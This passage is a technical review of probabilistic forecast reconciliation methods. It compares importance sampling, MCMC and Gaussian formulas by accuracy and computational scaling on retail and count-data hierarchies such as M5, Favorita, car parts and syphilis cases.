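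Zambon and colleagues first run the algorithm on the largest tree they can find, which here contains 40 of the upper series. They then use the result as the starting sample for one round of plain importance sampling, weighting each draw by the product of the densities of the 4 quarterly and 2 half-yearly sums. Plain importance sampling then has to handle only 6 constraints at once instead of 46. A different tree would give the same distribution but leave more constraints for importance sampling.

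The method works less well when the groups cross more thoroughly. For two products in two stores, the tree can include the store totals and the grand total, which leaves both product totals for the final round. With thousands of products, the final round would have to handle thousands of totals and would have the same weakness as plain importance sampling.

### The synthetic test

Zambon and colleagues tested the samplers on a tree with 8 bottom and 7 upper series, in which each upper series is the sum of the two series directly below it. The base forecasts were independent Gaussians, so the formula gave the exact answer. The bottom forecasts had a standard deviation of 2 and means chosen at random between 5 and 10. The upper forecasts had a standard deviation of 3 and means that were 10%, 30% or 50% above the sums of the bottom means. The 50% setting is extreme because, with typical bottom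 means, the forecast for the grand total would be 90 and the bottom forecasts would sum to 60, a gap of almost five times its standard deviation.

The table shows how far the samples were from the exact distribution, as reported in Zambon's thesis. The measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two importance samplers used 100,000 draws, and MCMC used four chains of 5,000. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

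| Upper means above bottom sums by | Plain importance sampling | Bottom-Up Importance Sampling | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.521 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

Plain importance sampling deteriorates quickly as the disagreement grows, while the new algorithm gets only slightly worse. Both must start from the bottom forecasts. MCMC is unaffected because its chain can move to wherever the reconciled distribution lies.

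In the published version of the test, MCMC took about 26 seconds for either Gaussian or Poisson forecasts. With 100,000 draws, Bottom-Up Importance Sampling took 0.15 seconds for Gaussian forecasts, 0.19 for Poisson forecasts given by a formula and 0.24 for Poisson forecasts available only as draws. Its speed advantage is smaller if both methods have to be equally accurate. With a disagreement of 50%, its average error in the reconciled means was 0.34% with 100,000 draws, compared with 0.07% for MCMC. A million draws reduced the error to 0.09% but took 2.2 seconds, which made it about 12 times as fast as MCMC rather than 180 times.

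The Poisson results are less conclusive about accuracy. There was no exact answer, so Zambon and colleagues used a much longer MCMC run of a million draws as the reference. The new algorithm's means were within about 0.2% of it, whether or not it used a formula for the forecasts. For the ordinary MCMC run, the paper reports an error of about 0.4% in its text but less than 0.1% in its table, so it is unclear which method estimated the means better.

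The new algorithm was also faster than MCMC on larger hierarchies. On a tree with 32 bottom and 31 upper series and a disagreement of 50%, it estimated the means to within about 0.5% in 0.9 seconds, while MCMC took 103 seconds. Plain importance sampling was still wrong by 20% after a million draws. For the weekly hierarchy with Gaussian forecasts, the thesis reports 1.5 seconds for the new algorithm and 1,065 seconds for MCMC. The error in the means was at most 0.21%.

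These tests measure how well a sampler reproduces the distribution defined by conditioning, not whether that distribution is a good forecast. The quality of the forecast depends on the base forecasts and on the assumption that they are independent.

### The assumption of independent base forecasts

Bottom-Up Importance Sampling assumes that the base forecasts of all the series are independent, although conditioning does not require this. In plain importance sampling, a forecaster with a joint model can replace the weight with π̂(Ab, b)/π̂_b(b), the density of the upper series at Ab given the bottom values b. The bottom-up algorithm is harder to adapt because it resamples the two branches separately and then joins them row by row. If B1 and B3 tend to rise together, this destroys their dependence. Dependence between B1 and B2 would survive because the algorithm always keeps that pair together.

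Zambon and colleagues note that the independence assumption is common for sums over time, the setting of their experiments. It is convenient there but implausible, because all the forecasts come from the history of one series. As in the Gaussian case, treating shared errors as independent makes the reconciled intervals too narrow. Corani and colleagues found that their reconciled intervals were sometimes too narrow and suggested correcting this by modelling the correlation between base forecasts. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, which extends conditioning to constraints such as ratios, also assumes independence between the two groups of forecasts and concedes that this "may be unrealistic in some applications".

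Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, proposes a method for counts and proportions that avoids weighting joint draws but still treats the bottom series as independent. She objects that reconciliation may needlessly alter forecasts already well calibrated. Her method calculates the distribution of each sum from the bottom forecasts, then multiplies the probability of each value u by exp(γu), choosing γ so that the mean matches the upper base forecast. In the Poisson example, the half-years imply a Poisson distribution with mean 6 for the year, and the method changes that mean to 9. But the half-years keep their means of 2 and 4. The result is not a coherent joint distribution in the sense used here unless the forecaster has already made the means add up.

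## Why does sampling become expensive with thousands of series?

Hollyman and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that reliance on sampling "severely limits scalability to larger problems involving thousands of time series". They are referring to their own Gibbs sampler from *Hierarchies Everywhere* and to the projection methods of Panagiotelis and colleagues and of Girolimetto and colleagues. The Gibbs sampler runs a long chain of dependent steps, whereas the projection methods multiply independent draws by a matrix. The closed-form formula also takes a lot of computation for large hierarchies, so some of the computational burden is not an argument against sampling.

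### Memory

A table of N draws of n series holds N × n numbers for each day of the forecast. With 10,000 draws of the 42,840 M5 series over 28 days, the table holds 12 billion numbers, or 96 GB in double precision (eight bytes per number). The covariance matrix W holds n² numbers regardless of the number of draws.

| Item | M5, 42,840 series | Favorita, 300,000 series | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
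| 10,000 draws, one day | 3.4 GB | 24 GB | N × n |
| 10,000 draws, 28 days | 96 GB | 672 GB | N × n × days |
| Covariance matrix | 14.7 GB | 720 GB | n² |

For a single day, 10,000 draws need less memory than the covariance matrix of any hierarchy with more than 10,000 series. If the forecaster assumes that W_h is a multiple of W_1, the formula can use one matrix for all 28 days and needs less memory than sampling on M5. Even with that assumption, it has no memory advantage on Favorita, which is larger.

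Most of the storage for draws is also avoidable. The upper series are sums, so the forecaster can keep only the bottom draws, and sales counts usually fit in two bytes instead of eight. This reduces the 96 GB to 17 GB. Simulating one day at a time and keeping only the nine quantiles that M5 requires reduces storage to 86 MB for the whole forecast. For a decision about total demand over a two-week delivery time, the forecaster must add up the days within each draw, but this only requires storing a running total per draw.

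Hollyman and colleagues use the memory needed to store W to show how quickly the problem grows. They give 0.4 GB for 1,000 series and 40 GB for 100,000, in single precision (four bytes per number). The second figure is right, but 1,000 series need only 4 MB, and 0.4 GB is the size for 10,000. Their broader point still holds. They note that large retailers can have billions of combinations of store and product, and a full matrix for one billion series would take eight billion GB. Any method that uses a full W needs this memory, whether or not it draws samples.

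### Computing with W and estimating it

Both MinT and joint Gaussian simulation usually start by factorising W, which means finding a triangular matrix L with LL' = W. A draw is then ŷ + Lz, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The factorisation takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations for n series, so Favorita, with seven times as many series as M5, needs 343 times as many operations. The totals are 2.6 × 10¹³ for M5 and 9 × 10¹⁵ for Favorita. A computer that does 100 billion operations a second would need about four minutes for M5 and 25 hours for Favorita.

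In their 2026 study of large hierarchies, Zambon and colleagues call MinT with a full covariance matrix computationally infeasible for both Favorita and M5. This is clearly true for Favorita on their laptop, which had 64 GB of memory. M5 looks borderline, since its matrix would fit in memory with room for a few copies. Hollyman and colleagues say that MinT has to invert a matrix with at least n_b rows, but the Bayesian form of the formula only has to invert one with n_u rows.

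Simulation can sometimes avoid building the covariance matrix W, even when W is too large to store. The residual bootstrap doesn't need W because it copies the errors of all series together from each past date it draws. A Gaussian version multiplies the errors of each past date by an independent standard normal number, adds up the results over all T dates and divides by √T. If the past errors average zero, the covariance of these draws is exactly the sample covariance matrix. For M5, the method needs the 83 million past errors, which take 0.7 GB. Mixing in independent noise for each series gives draws from the shrunk version of W.

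Computational shortcuts don't make W easier to estimate. With T past dates, the sample covariance matrix has a rank of at most T. For M5 this leaves at least 40,899 independent combinations of series with an estimated error variance of zero, as though the forecaster knew them perfectly. The estimate also contains chance correlations. In 227 days of data on 300,000 unrelated series with Gaussian errors, a handful of the 45 billion pairs would have a sample correlation above 0.4. Draws based on the estimate reproduce these mistakes, and so do the formula's weights and variances.

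### Applying the map to each draw

Projection time is proportional to the number of draws. If G is a full matrix, M5 needs 1.3 billion multiplications per draw and about as many additions. At 100 billion operations a second, 10,000 draws for each of 28 days would take about two hours. This repeated work is specific to sampling, because the closed-form formula applies the map to the means only once and obtains the variances separately.

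The two hours assume full matrices, but the aggregation matrix A is mostly zeros. Each bottom series in M5 belongs to 11 upper series, so A has about 335,000 ones among its 377 million entries. Software that skips the zeros can aggregate a bottom draw with about 335,000 additions. The rows of the table also do not affect one another, so eight processors can each take an eighth of them.

Corani and colleagues raise a different objection to the method of Panagiotelis and colleagues, which learns G by minimising a score. They write that optimising every entry of G "structurally limits its scalability". This is a fair criticism of learning G, but it does not apply to projection with a map the forecaster already has.

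### How many draws are enough?

The number of independent draws needed to reach a given accuracy for each series does not depend on the number of series. The mean of N draws has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the series. For a quantile at level p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N) divided by the density at that quantile. For a Gaussian distribution, the errors are as follows.

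| Draws | Standard error of the median | Standard error of the 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040σ | 0.154σ |
| 10,000 | 0.013σ | 0.049σ |

Estimating the 99.5% quantile, the highest that M5 requires, takes about 15 times as many draws as estimating the median to the same precision. With 1,000 draws, only about five lie above it. The number of independent draws needed doesn't depend on the number of series, so 10,000 work as well for a hierarchy of 300,000 series as for one of three. The number of series starts to matter when the draws are weighted or dependent, because the forecaster may then need far more than 10,000 draws to match 10,000 independent ones.

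### Weighting for many constraints at once

The example of the two stores shows how fast the loss can grow. The base forecasts are N(10, 4) and N(20, 9) for the stores and N(36, 12) for their total. In importance sampling, the forecaster draws the two stores, adds them to get X, and weights the draw by the density w of the forecast for the total at X. For a large number of draws, the effective sample size divided by N approaches

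(E w)² / E(w²)

where E is the average over the store forecasts. X has the distribution N(30, 13). Averaging the density of N(36, 12) over it gives the density at 36 of a Gaussian with mean 30 and variance 13 + 12 = 25, which is 0.0388. Squaring a Gaussian density halves its variance and changes its height, so E(w²) is the density at 36 of N(30, 13 + 6), divided by 2√(12π). That comes to 0.00289. The ratio is 0.0388²/0.00289 = 0.52, so 10,000 draws are worth about 5,200.

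For a bottom sum with variance v, an upper forecast with variance s² and a gap of d between their means, the same steps give

s√(2v + s²)/(v + s²) × exp(−d²v / ((v + s²)(2v + s²)))

The first factor, 0.85 in the example, reflects a loss from weighting that remains even when the two means agree. This loss becomes severe when the upper forecast is very precise, because few draws then fall in its narrow range. The second factor, 0.61, reflects the loss from incoherence.

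Suppose a company has ten such families, each with two stores and a total, and all the forecasts are independent. If the forecaster weights complete draws of all 20 stores, each weight is the product of ten family weights. Because the family weights are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so the effective share is 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.15%. The 10,000 draws then give an effective sample of about 15. With 20 families, an effective sample of 1,000 would take more than 400 million draws.

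Weighting each family separately, as Bottom-Up Importance Sampling does, avoids this. Each family starts with an effective sample of about 5,200, which resampling noise lowers to roughly 3,400. The losses no longer multiply, because the algorithm can keep a pair that fits one family's total even if the other nine pairs in its draw fit badly. An estimate for the company's total is about as precise, relative to its spread, as one for a single family. Adding a forecast of the company's total would require another round of weighting, which would keep 87% of the sample if the forecast had the same mean and variance as the sum of the reconciled families.

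M5, however, is a grouped hierarchy, not a single tree. Its largest tree runs from each product in each store up through states, products, departments and categories to the grand total, and contains 12,207 of the 12,350 upper series. The remaining 143 include the sales of each of 7 departments in each of 10 stores, and the algorithm would have to weight its draws for all 143 jointly. If the 70 store-department totals acted like independent families whose forecasts agreed perfectly, the effective share would be 0.854⁷⁰, or about 0.0016%. An effective sample of 1,000 would then take about 60 million draws, and impractically many if the forecasts were as incoherent as in the example.

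### Why incoherence makes samplers fail

In the example, changing only the mean of the total's forecast shows how sensitive the weights are to disagreement. The last two columns give the number of draws needed for an effective sample of 1,000.

| Forecast of the total | Gap | Effective share, one family | Draws needed, one family | Draws needed, ten families weighted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
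| 30 | 0 | 85% | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 36 | 6 | 52% | 1,900 | 670,000 |
| 42 | 12 | 12% | 8,400 | 1.7 trillion |
| 48 | 18 | 1.0% | 99,000 | about 10²³ |
| 60 | 30 | 0.0004% | 260 million | about 10⁵⁷ |

In the last row, the reconciled total has a mean of 45.6, which is more than four standard deviations above the mean of the draws. Of 10,000 draws, most likely none would reach it. The few highest draws would get nearly all the weight, although they would still be too low.

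Zambon and colleagues link the unevenness of the weights to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and reconciled bottom distributions, which follows the same pattern. For one family in the example, the divergence is 0.17 when the forecasts agree and 0.95 when the gap is 6. The increase is proportional to the square of the gap. Divergences add up across independent families, so ten families, each with a gap of 6, have a total divergence of 9.5.

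Their simulations separate the effects of size and incoherence. The table gives the average error in the reconciled means under plain importance sampling, for trees of 15 and 63 series. The percentages at the top measure how far the upper means exceeded the sums of the bottom means.

| Draws | 15 series, 10% | 63 series, 10% | 63 series, 30% | 63 series, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.39% | 6.72% | 17.13% | 23.96% |
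| 100,000 | 0.13% | 2.78% | 16.05% | 21.61% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 1.00% | 16.25% | 20.11% |

With 10,000 draws and the same 10% disagreement, moving from 15 series to 63 raised the error 17-fold. More draws still reduced that error. At 30% disagreement, a hundred times as many draws barely changed the error, presumably because hardly any of them fell near the reconciled distribution. Weighting each family separately kept the error at 0.21% with 100,000 draws at that level of disagreement.

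Large hierarchies also tend to be more incoherent, as measured by the gap relative to its standard deviation. Suppose that each product has a forecast with mean 1 and variance 1, that the forecasts are independent, and that the forecast for their total is 10% higher than their sum. For 400 products, the gap is 40 and the standard deviation of the sum is 20, so the total is two standard deviations away. For 10,000 products, the gap is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100, so the total is ten standard deviations away. A 10% disagreement is ordinary in retail, but assuming independence makes it look almost impossible for 10,000 products. In reality, the products' errors would be correlated, so the true standard deviation of the sum would be much larger.

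For their 2026 study, Zambon and colleagues tried the conditioning methods in the R package bayesRecon on M5 and Favorita, but the package failed on both with numerical errors. They explain that one of these methods builds the distribution of each sum from independent bottom forecasts, so the distribution is too narrow. Draws from the upper forecasts then fall on values that have zero probability under the bottom forecasts. Published tests of conditioning on M5 are smaller, and *Reconciliation of M5 hierarchy with mixed-type forecasts* (Azzimonti, Zambon and colleagues, 2024) reconciles a single store.

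The package's importance sampler issues a warning if the effective sample size falls below 200 or below 1% of the draws, according to the documentation from IDSIA, the Swiss institute that develops the package. The two limits are the same at the default of 20,000 draws. If all the weights are zero, the sampler issues a warning and ignores the upper forecast. The output still adds up, so a user who has switched off the warnings could mistake it for a reconciled forecast. The top-down function discards upper draws that the bottom forecasts cannot match, and stops with an error if it has to discard more than half.

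### Chains

Incoherence does less harm to MCMC, whose running time depends on the number of steps and the work in each one. In Zambon and colleagues' minimal program for three series, a step took about 0.4 milliseconds, more than 90% of it spent calculating the probability of accepting the proposed change. For M5, a step that changes every bottom series has to evaluate the forecasts of all 42,840 series.

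Such steps also have to be small, because the acceptance probability multiplies the effects of all the changes. To have a reasonable chance of acceptance, a simple random-walk sampler must shrink each change roughly in proportion to 1/√n_b. A random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance. The number of steps per useful draw therefore grows in proportion to n_b, and the total work grows roughly with the square of the hierarchy's size.

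Changing one series at a time keeps the computation per step small, since a bottom series in M5 affects only 11 sums. But the chain then moves slowly when the upper forecasts are precise. In a Gibbs sampler for the two stores that draws A given B and then B given A, the correlation between consecutive draws of A is the square of the correlation between the stores in the reconciled distribution. In the example that is (−0.33)² = 0.11, and 10,000 passes give about the same precision as 8,100 independent draws. If the forecast of the total had a variance of 0.12 instead of 12, the stores would have a correlation of −0.98, and 10,000 passes would be equivalent to only about 210 independent draws. The sampler could then change A only slightly while B stays fixed, because a larger change would take the total outside its narrow range.

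More advanced samplers use the slope of the density to make longer moves, but they do not remove the problem. Zambon and colleagues used one in their Gaussian tests, and its running time rose from 27 seconds for 15 series to 103 seconds for 63. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of series, a single day's forecast for M5 would take about 19 hours.

Extra processors help less than they do with independent draws, because each additional chain has to discard its early steps. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, Nugteren and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 steps on a high-performance computing system and discarded half of each. The remaining 10,000 draws had effective sample sizes above 1,500. For about 445 tourism series, fitting and sampling took less than two hours per training window. A tighter penalty on incoherence raised this to as much as four hours,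 and with a still tighter one the sampler did not converge. Nugteren and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was wrong and that no solution could be much more coherent. The penalty may also have prevented convergence by confining the parameters to a thin region, which a sampler explores slowly even when the model is right.

The Gibbs sampler in *Hierarchies Everywhere* is much faster, but it still takes about three minutes per forecast month, or about six and a half hours for all 131 starting dates. The paper states that the sampler can easily handle several hundred bottom series, far fewer than the 30,490 in M5. When Hollyman and colleagues later judged sampling impractical in large hierarchies, they were referring to this kind of algorithm.

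Chains have the advantage of averaging over unknown weights, factors and covariances, although the multivariate t formula of Carrara and colleagues does part of this averaging without sampling.

### Scoring

Evaluating forecasts from draws can take more computation than making them. The energy score includes the expected distance between two independent draws. With 10,000 draws there are 50 million pairs, and comparing each pair across the 42,840 series of M5 takes 2.1 trillion subtractions for one day. *Hierarchies Everywhere* instead takes two sets of draws and compares each draw in one set with a single draw in the other. With 10,000 pairs, this takes about 430 million subtractions, one five-thousandth as many, but the estimate is noisier.

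Scores for single series take less computation, because the software only has to sort each series' draws or find a few quantiles, but this still takes time with 300,000 series. In Zambon and colleagues' 2026 study, adding up the bottom draws and extracting the quantiles took 18 seconds for M5 and almost five minutes for Favorita. A Gaussian formula gives the quantiles of each series directly. However, its joint log score requires factorising the covariance matrix of the bottom series, so computation time again grows with the cube of the number of bottom series.

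### Do independent draws scale?

The same study's timings directly test the claim that sampling is the bottleneck. Zambon and colleagues ran the following methods on one laptop, without using its graphics processor. The times are medians over seven runs and include making the base forecasts.

| Method | M5, minutes | Favorita, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Past days used as draws | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Least squares reconciliation with a diagonal W | 0.47 | 40.02 |
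| Draws of upper series, split among the products | 4.45 | 17.38 |
| Independent draws for every bottom series, then added up | 5.99 | 30.24 |

The least squares method was the slowest on Favorita, even though it ignored correlations, used very simple base forecasts and skipped the zeros in the matrices. It took 85 times as long with seven times as many series, which Zambon and colleagues attribute to the reconciliation step. All three methods based on draws were faster. The first needs almost no calculation, because the sales on any past day already add up across the hierarchy. It was much less accurate than least squares on M5 but more accurate on Favorita.

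The method that splits draws of upper series, run in parallel on eight processor cores, took 52 seconds to sample for M5 and 632 seconds for Favorita, a 12-fold increase for about five times as many bottom series. Sampling time may have grown faster than the number of series because Favorita's products sell in larger numbers, so there are more ways to split each total. It still grew much more slowly than the computation required by least squares.

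These timings contradict Hollyman and colleagues' claim if it is applied to all sampling. The claim holds for their Gibbs sampler and other chains, and would also hold for importance sampling with many constraints at once, but it does not hold for projection. The main obstacles in projection are the full covariance matrix and the map, which the closed-form formula also needs.

The computation grows very rapidly when a method first generates draws that ignore the constraints and then searches among them for the few that satisfy all of them. Constrained draws can avoid this search and take little computation. If the draws are jointly Gaussian, projecting them with MinT's weights gives exact draws from the conditional distribution without weighting or rejecting any. Splitting an upper draw among its products also satisfies the sum from the start. Free draws usually scale well, but they become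 slow if they require factorising a full W.

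## What does a Gaussian formula lose when the individual series are small counts?

The Gaussian formula gives every series a symmetric, continuous distribution. This is reasonable for a store's total sales, but not for a product that sells 0, 0, 1 and 0 units on four consecutive days. If the product's sales follow a Poisson distribution with the same average, 0.25 units a day, the variance is also 0.25, so a Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of 0.5.

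| | Poisson | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of negative sales | 0 | 31% |
| Probability of exactly zero | 78% | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% interval | 0 to 1 | −0.57 to 1.07 |
| 97.5% quantile | 2 | 1.23 |

The Poisson distribution is strongly skewed, with most of its probability at zero and a long tail to the right. The Gaussian underestimates the probability of busy days. It puts the probability of selling more than 1.5 units at 0.6%, while the Poisson probability of selling two or more is 2.6%. A retailer who wants to meet demand on 97.5% of days needs two units in stock, but the Gaussian 97.5% quantile rounds to one.

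Rounding Gaussian draws to whole numbers and setting negative ones to zero only partly solves the problem. It gives zero sales a probability of 69%, but raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.31. For 400 such products, it would raise the forecast of total sales from 100 to 126.

The formula's mean can also differ from the one that conditioning gives. Suppose two products each have a Poisson forecast with mean 0.5, and an independent forecast of their total is Poisson with mean 1. The product means already sum to the mean of the total, so the Gaussian formula leaves all three unchanged. Under conditioning, the probability that the total equals s is proportional to 1/(s!)², which lowers the mean of the total to 0.70 and that of each product to 0.35. This happens because all three forecasts make low sales likely, and conditioning treats them as independent evidence. If they all come from the same sales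 history and were accurate to begin with, the Gaussian formula gives the right means and conditioning gives means that are 30% too low.

### Car parts and syphilis cases

In their 2022 paper on importance sampling, Zambon and colleagues tested the formula on two count datasets. The first contains monthly sales of 1,046 car parts. They also summed each part's sales over periods of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months. The second contains 50 series of weekly syphilis cases in the United States, summed over 2, 4, 13, 26 and 52 weeks. They left out the most extreme series, those with the fewest sales or the longest gaps between cases.

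The base forecasts were draws from a regression model for counts, covering the next year. Zambon and colleagues reconciled them in three ways: by fitting Gaussians to the draws and applying the formula, by fitting negative binomial distributions and using Bottom-Up Importance Sampling, and by running Bottom-Up Importance Sampling directly on the draws.

The table compares each method with the unreconciled forecasts using a skill score, which is the reduction in the score divided by the average of the two scores. Positive values are improvements. A skill score of 0.5 means the reconciled score is 40% lower than the unreconciled one, and −0.5 means it is 67% higher.

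| Data and score | Gaussian | Negative binomial | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, energy score | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Car parts, MASE, all levels | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Car parts, MASE, monthly | −1.02 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Car parts, interval score, all levels | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Syphilis, energy score | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Syphilis, MASE, all levels | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Syphilis, MASE, weekly | −0.63 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
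| Syphilis, interval score, all levels | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Syphilis, interval score, annual | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Both count methods did better than the Gaussian formula on every score in the table. The Gaussian formula's loss in MASE was largest for the shortest periods and shrank as counts were summed over longer ones, to −0.26 for annual car part sales and −0.05 for annual syphilis cases. Annual sums are larger and more symmetric, so a Gaussian distribution fits them better.

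The energy scores need a different explanation. The paper defines this score with squared distances, which makes it equal to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, so the spread and shape of the distribution have no effect. If Zambon and colleagues calculated it as printed, the large gap on car parts shows that the count methods had better means as well as better shapes. Conditioning can move the means of small counts in ways that the Gaussian formula cannot, as in the example of the two products.

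Working directly with draws was slightly better on average than fitting negative binomials, and Zambon and colleagues suggest that the fitting step adds error. For annual car part sales, however, the interval score improved by 0.40 with fitted distributions and by only 0.22 with draws.

A better shape was not enough for syphilis cases summed over 13, 26 and 52 weeks, where all three methods gave worse intervals than the unreconciled forecasts. The methods treat the forecasts for different periods as independent, which probably made the intervals for the long periods too narrow.

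### Mixed conditioning

In a retail hierarchy, a product's sales are small counts, but a store's sales may reach thousands of units a day. A Gaussian then describes the upper series well but the bottom series poorly. *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods for such hierarchies, mixed conditioning and top-down conditioning.

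Mixed conditioning is plain importance sampling with a joint Gaussian forecast for the upper series. The reconciled probability of a set of bottom values b is

π̃(b) ∝ π̂_b(b) × N(Ab; û, Σ_u)

where the last factor is the density, at the sums Ab, of a Gaussian with mean û and covariance Σ_u. The code in *R/reconc_MixCond.R* draws every bottom series separately from its own count distribution and uses this density as the weight. All the bottom values remain whole numbers, and the upper forecasts can be correlated with each other. The weights still cover all the upper series at once, so they can become very uneven.

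### Top-down conditioning

Top-down conditioning needs no weights. It starts from the upper forecasts and uses the bottom forecasts only to divide them up:

1. Reconcile the Gaussian upper forecasts with each other, using the closed-form formula and ignoring the bottom series.
2. Draw values for the lowest upper series, such as the departments of a store, and round them to whole numbers.
3. Split each department's draw among its products.
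4. Add up the products to obtain all the upper series.

The third step is the difficult one because there are so many possible splits. Ten units can be divided among the 416 products in M5's hobby department in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways. The algorithm avoids listing them all by arranging the products in a binary tree. It joins the products into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and continues until one group contains the whole department.

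Working up the tree, the algorithm calculates the distribution of each group's sales by convolution. If the left half of a group sells j units with probability p_L(j) and the right half sells k units with probability p_R(k), the whole group sells s units with probability

Σ p_L(j) p_R(s − j)

where the sum runs over j from 0 to s. This assumes that the two halves are independent.

Suppose four products each sell either one unit or none. Products 1 and 2 each sell one with probability 0.5, and products 3 and 4 each sell one with probability 0.2. Convolution gives the first pair total sales of 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the second pair the same totals with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04.

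The algorithm then works down the tree. Suppose a draw for the department is 2. Both units could belong to the first pair (0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16), each pair could have one (0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16), or both could belong to the second pair (0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01). Dividing by the sum, 0.33, gives probabilities of 48.5%, 48.5% and 3%, which the algorithm uses to draw a split at random. If each pair gets one unit, the algorithm then randomly assigns that unit to one of the pair's two products, which are equally likely in this example.

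For 416 products, this takes 415 two-way splits on nine levels. Each draw from the upper forecast directly gives one coherent draw for the products. The code in *R/reconc_TDcond.R* saves time by calculating the probabilities of a split only once for each distinct total. If a pair of products sells at most five units in every draw, six calculations are enough for all 10,000 draws.

Mixed conditioning and top-down conditioning split a given total in the same way but give the total different distributions. Mixed conditioning multiplies the upper forecast by the distribution that the product forecasts imply for their sum, while top-down conditioning uses only the upper forecast. An example in IDSIA's package documentation has two products, each with a Poisson forecast of mean 15, and a Gaussian forecast of their total with mean 40 and variance 25. The table adds the result of the Gaussian formula,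 using the same means and variances.

| Method | Mean of each product | Mean of total | Variance of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Gaussian formula | 17.7 | 35.5 | 13.6 |
| Mixed conditioning | 17.8 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Top-down conditioning | 20.0 | 40.0 | 25.6 |

With means as high as 15, the count distributions are nearly Gaussian, so mixed conditioning and the Gaussian formula almost agree. Top-down conditioning leaves the total forecast unchanged and raises both product forecasts to match it. This makes sense if the total is much easier to forecast than the products. But if the product forecasts include information that the upper model lacks, such as a planned promotion, the total forecast will not reflect it.

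Top-down conditioning also requires each bottom series to belong to one of the lowest upper series. If a product sits directly under the store total, the user has to add an artificial department containing only that product.

### One Walmart store on one day

Azzimonti and colleagues published a worked example with one of the Californian stores in M5. The store has 3,049 products and 11 upper series (7 departments, 3 categories and the store total). They forecast a single day and estimated the upper covariance from past errors, with shrinkage. For the Gaussian formula, they replaced each product's count distribution with an independent Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

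Excluding the time for the base forecasts, the Gaussian formula took 0.44 seconds, mixed conditioning 14.69 seconds and top-down conditioning 11.42 seconds. The two sampling methods are hard to rank because mixed conditioning used 50,000 draws and top-down conditioning only 10,000. Their order also reverses in a Python version of the package, for which *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation with bayesRecon* (Biswas and Zambon, 2025) reports 17.77 seconds for mixed and 22.81 seconds for top-down conditioning on the same store.

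Azzimonti and colleagues use the same skill score as in the car parts test, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the series. The ranked probability score (RPS) is the version of the CRPS used for counts.

| Score | Series | Gaussian | Mixed | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | Upper | −23.44 | −12.61 | 0.16 |
| MASE | Bottom | −89.48 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| Interval score | Upper | −66.19 | −73.49 | 1.64 |
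| Interval score | Bottom | −36.83 | 0.22 | 2.15 |
| RPS | Upper | −30.69 | −24.99 | −1.30 |
| RPS | Bottom | −55.62 | 2.02 | 3.90 |

Only top-down conditioning avoided serious damage, and its gains over the unreconciled forecasts were small. It slightly worsened the RPS of the upper series.

Comparing the Gaussian formula with mixed conditioning helps to separate two causes of the formula's loss. Both methods treat the products as independent, but mixed conditioning keeps their count distributions. At the bottom level, keeping those distributions removed almost all of the loss, so their shape was the main problem there. For the upper series, mixed conditioning did about as badly as the formula, and worse on the interval score, so the shape of the product forecasts cannot explain the damage to the totals. The assumption of independence is the more likely cause.

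The results for the upper series are weak evidence, because 11 overlapping sums on one day provide very few independent observations. The 2024 paper is broader, with 14 successive one-day forecasts for each of the ten stores. Azzimonti and colleagues base their example on that paper and describe top-down conditioning as the more reliable of the two methods in high dimensions.

### How far MASE exaggerates the loss

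The figure of −89 for the bottom series makes the Gaussian formula look worse than it is. MASE uses absolute errors, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. For the product that sells 0.25 units a day, the median of the count forecast is zero, which is exactly right on 78% of days. The Gaussian median equals its mean, 0.25, so it always has some error because daily sales are whole numbers.

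The skill score then magnifies the difference. The script for the example, *mixed reconciliation*, calculates the score for each series before averaging. If a product sells nothing and the count forecast has a median of zero, the unreconciled error is zero. Any forecast with a nonzero error then scores −200, the worst possible score, whether it is wrong by 0.01 units or by 10. The average would be about −89 if 45% of the products scored −200 and the rest showed no change.

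The next table shows the size of the effect for this one product, assuming its sales are Poisson. The last column averages the skill score over days, just as the M5 example averages it over products.

| Score | Count forecast | Gaussian forecast | Increase in expected score | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | 0.25 | 0.39 | 56% | −150 |
| 90% interval score | 1.58 | 2.18 | 38% | −47 |
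| RPS | 0.20 | 0.27 | 33% | −80 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

The Gaussian has the right mean and variance, but its average skill score on absolute error is −150. Its RPS, which measures the accuracy of the whole distribution, is only a third higher than the count forecast's. That increase of roughly one-third is a fairer measure of how much the wrong shape worsens the forecast for a slow-selling product.

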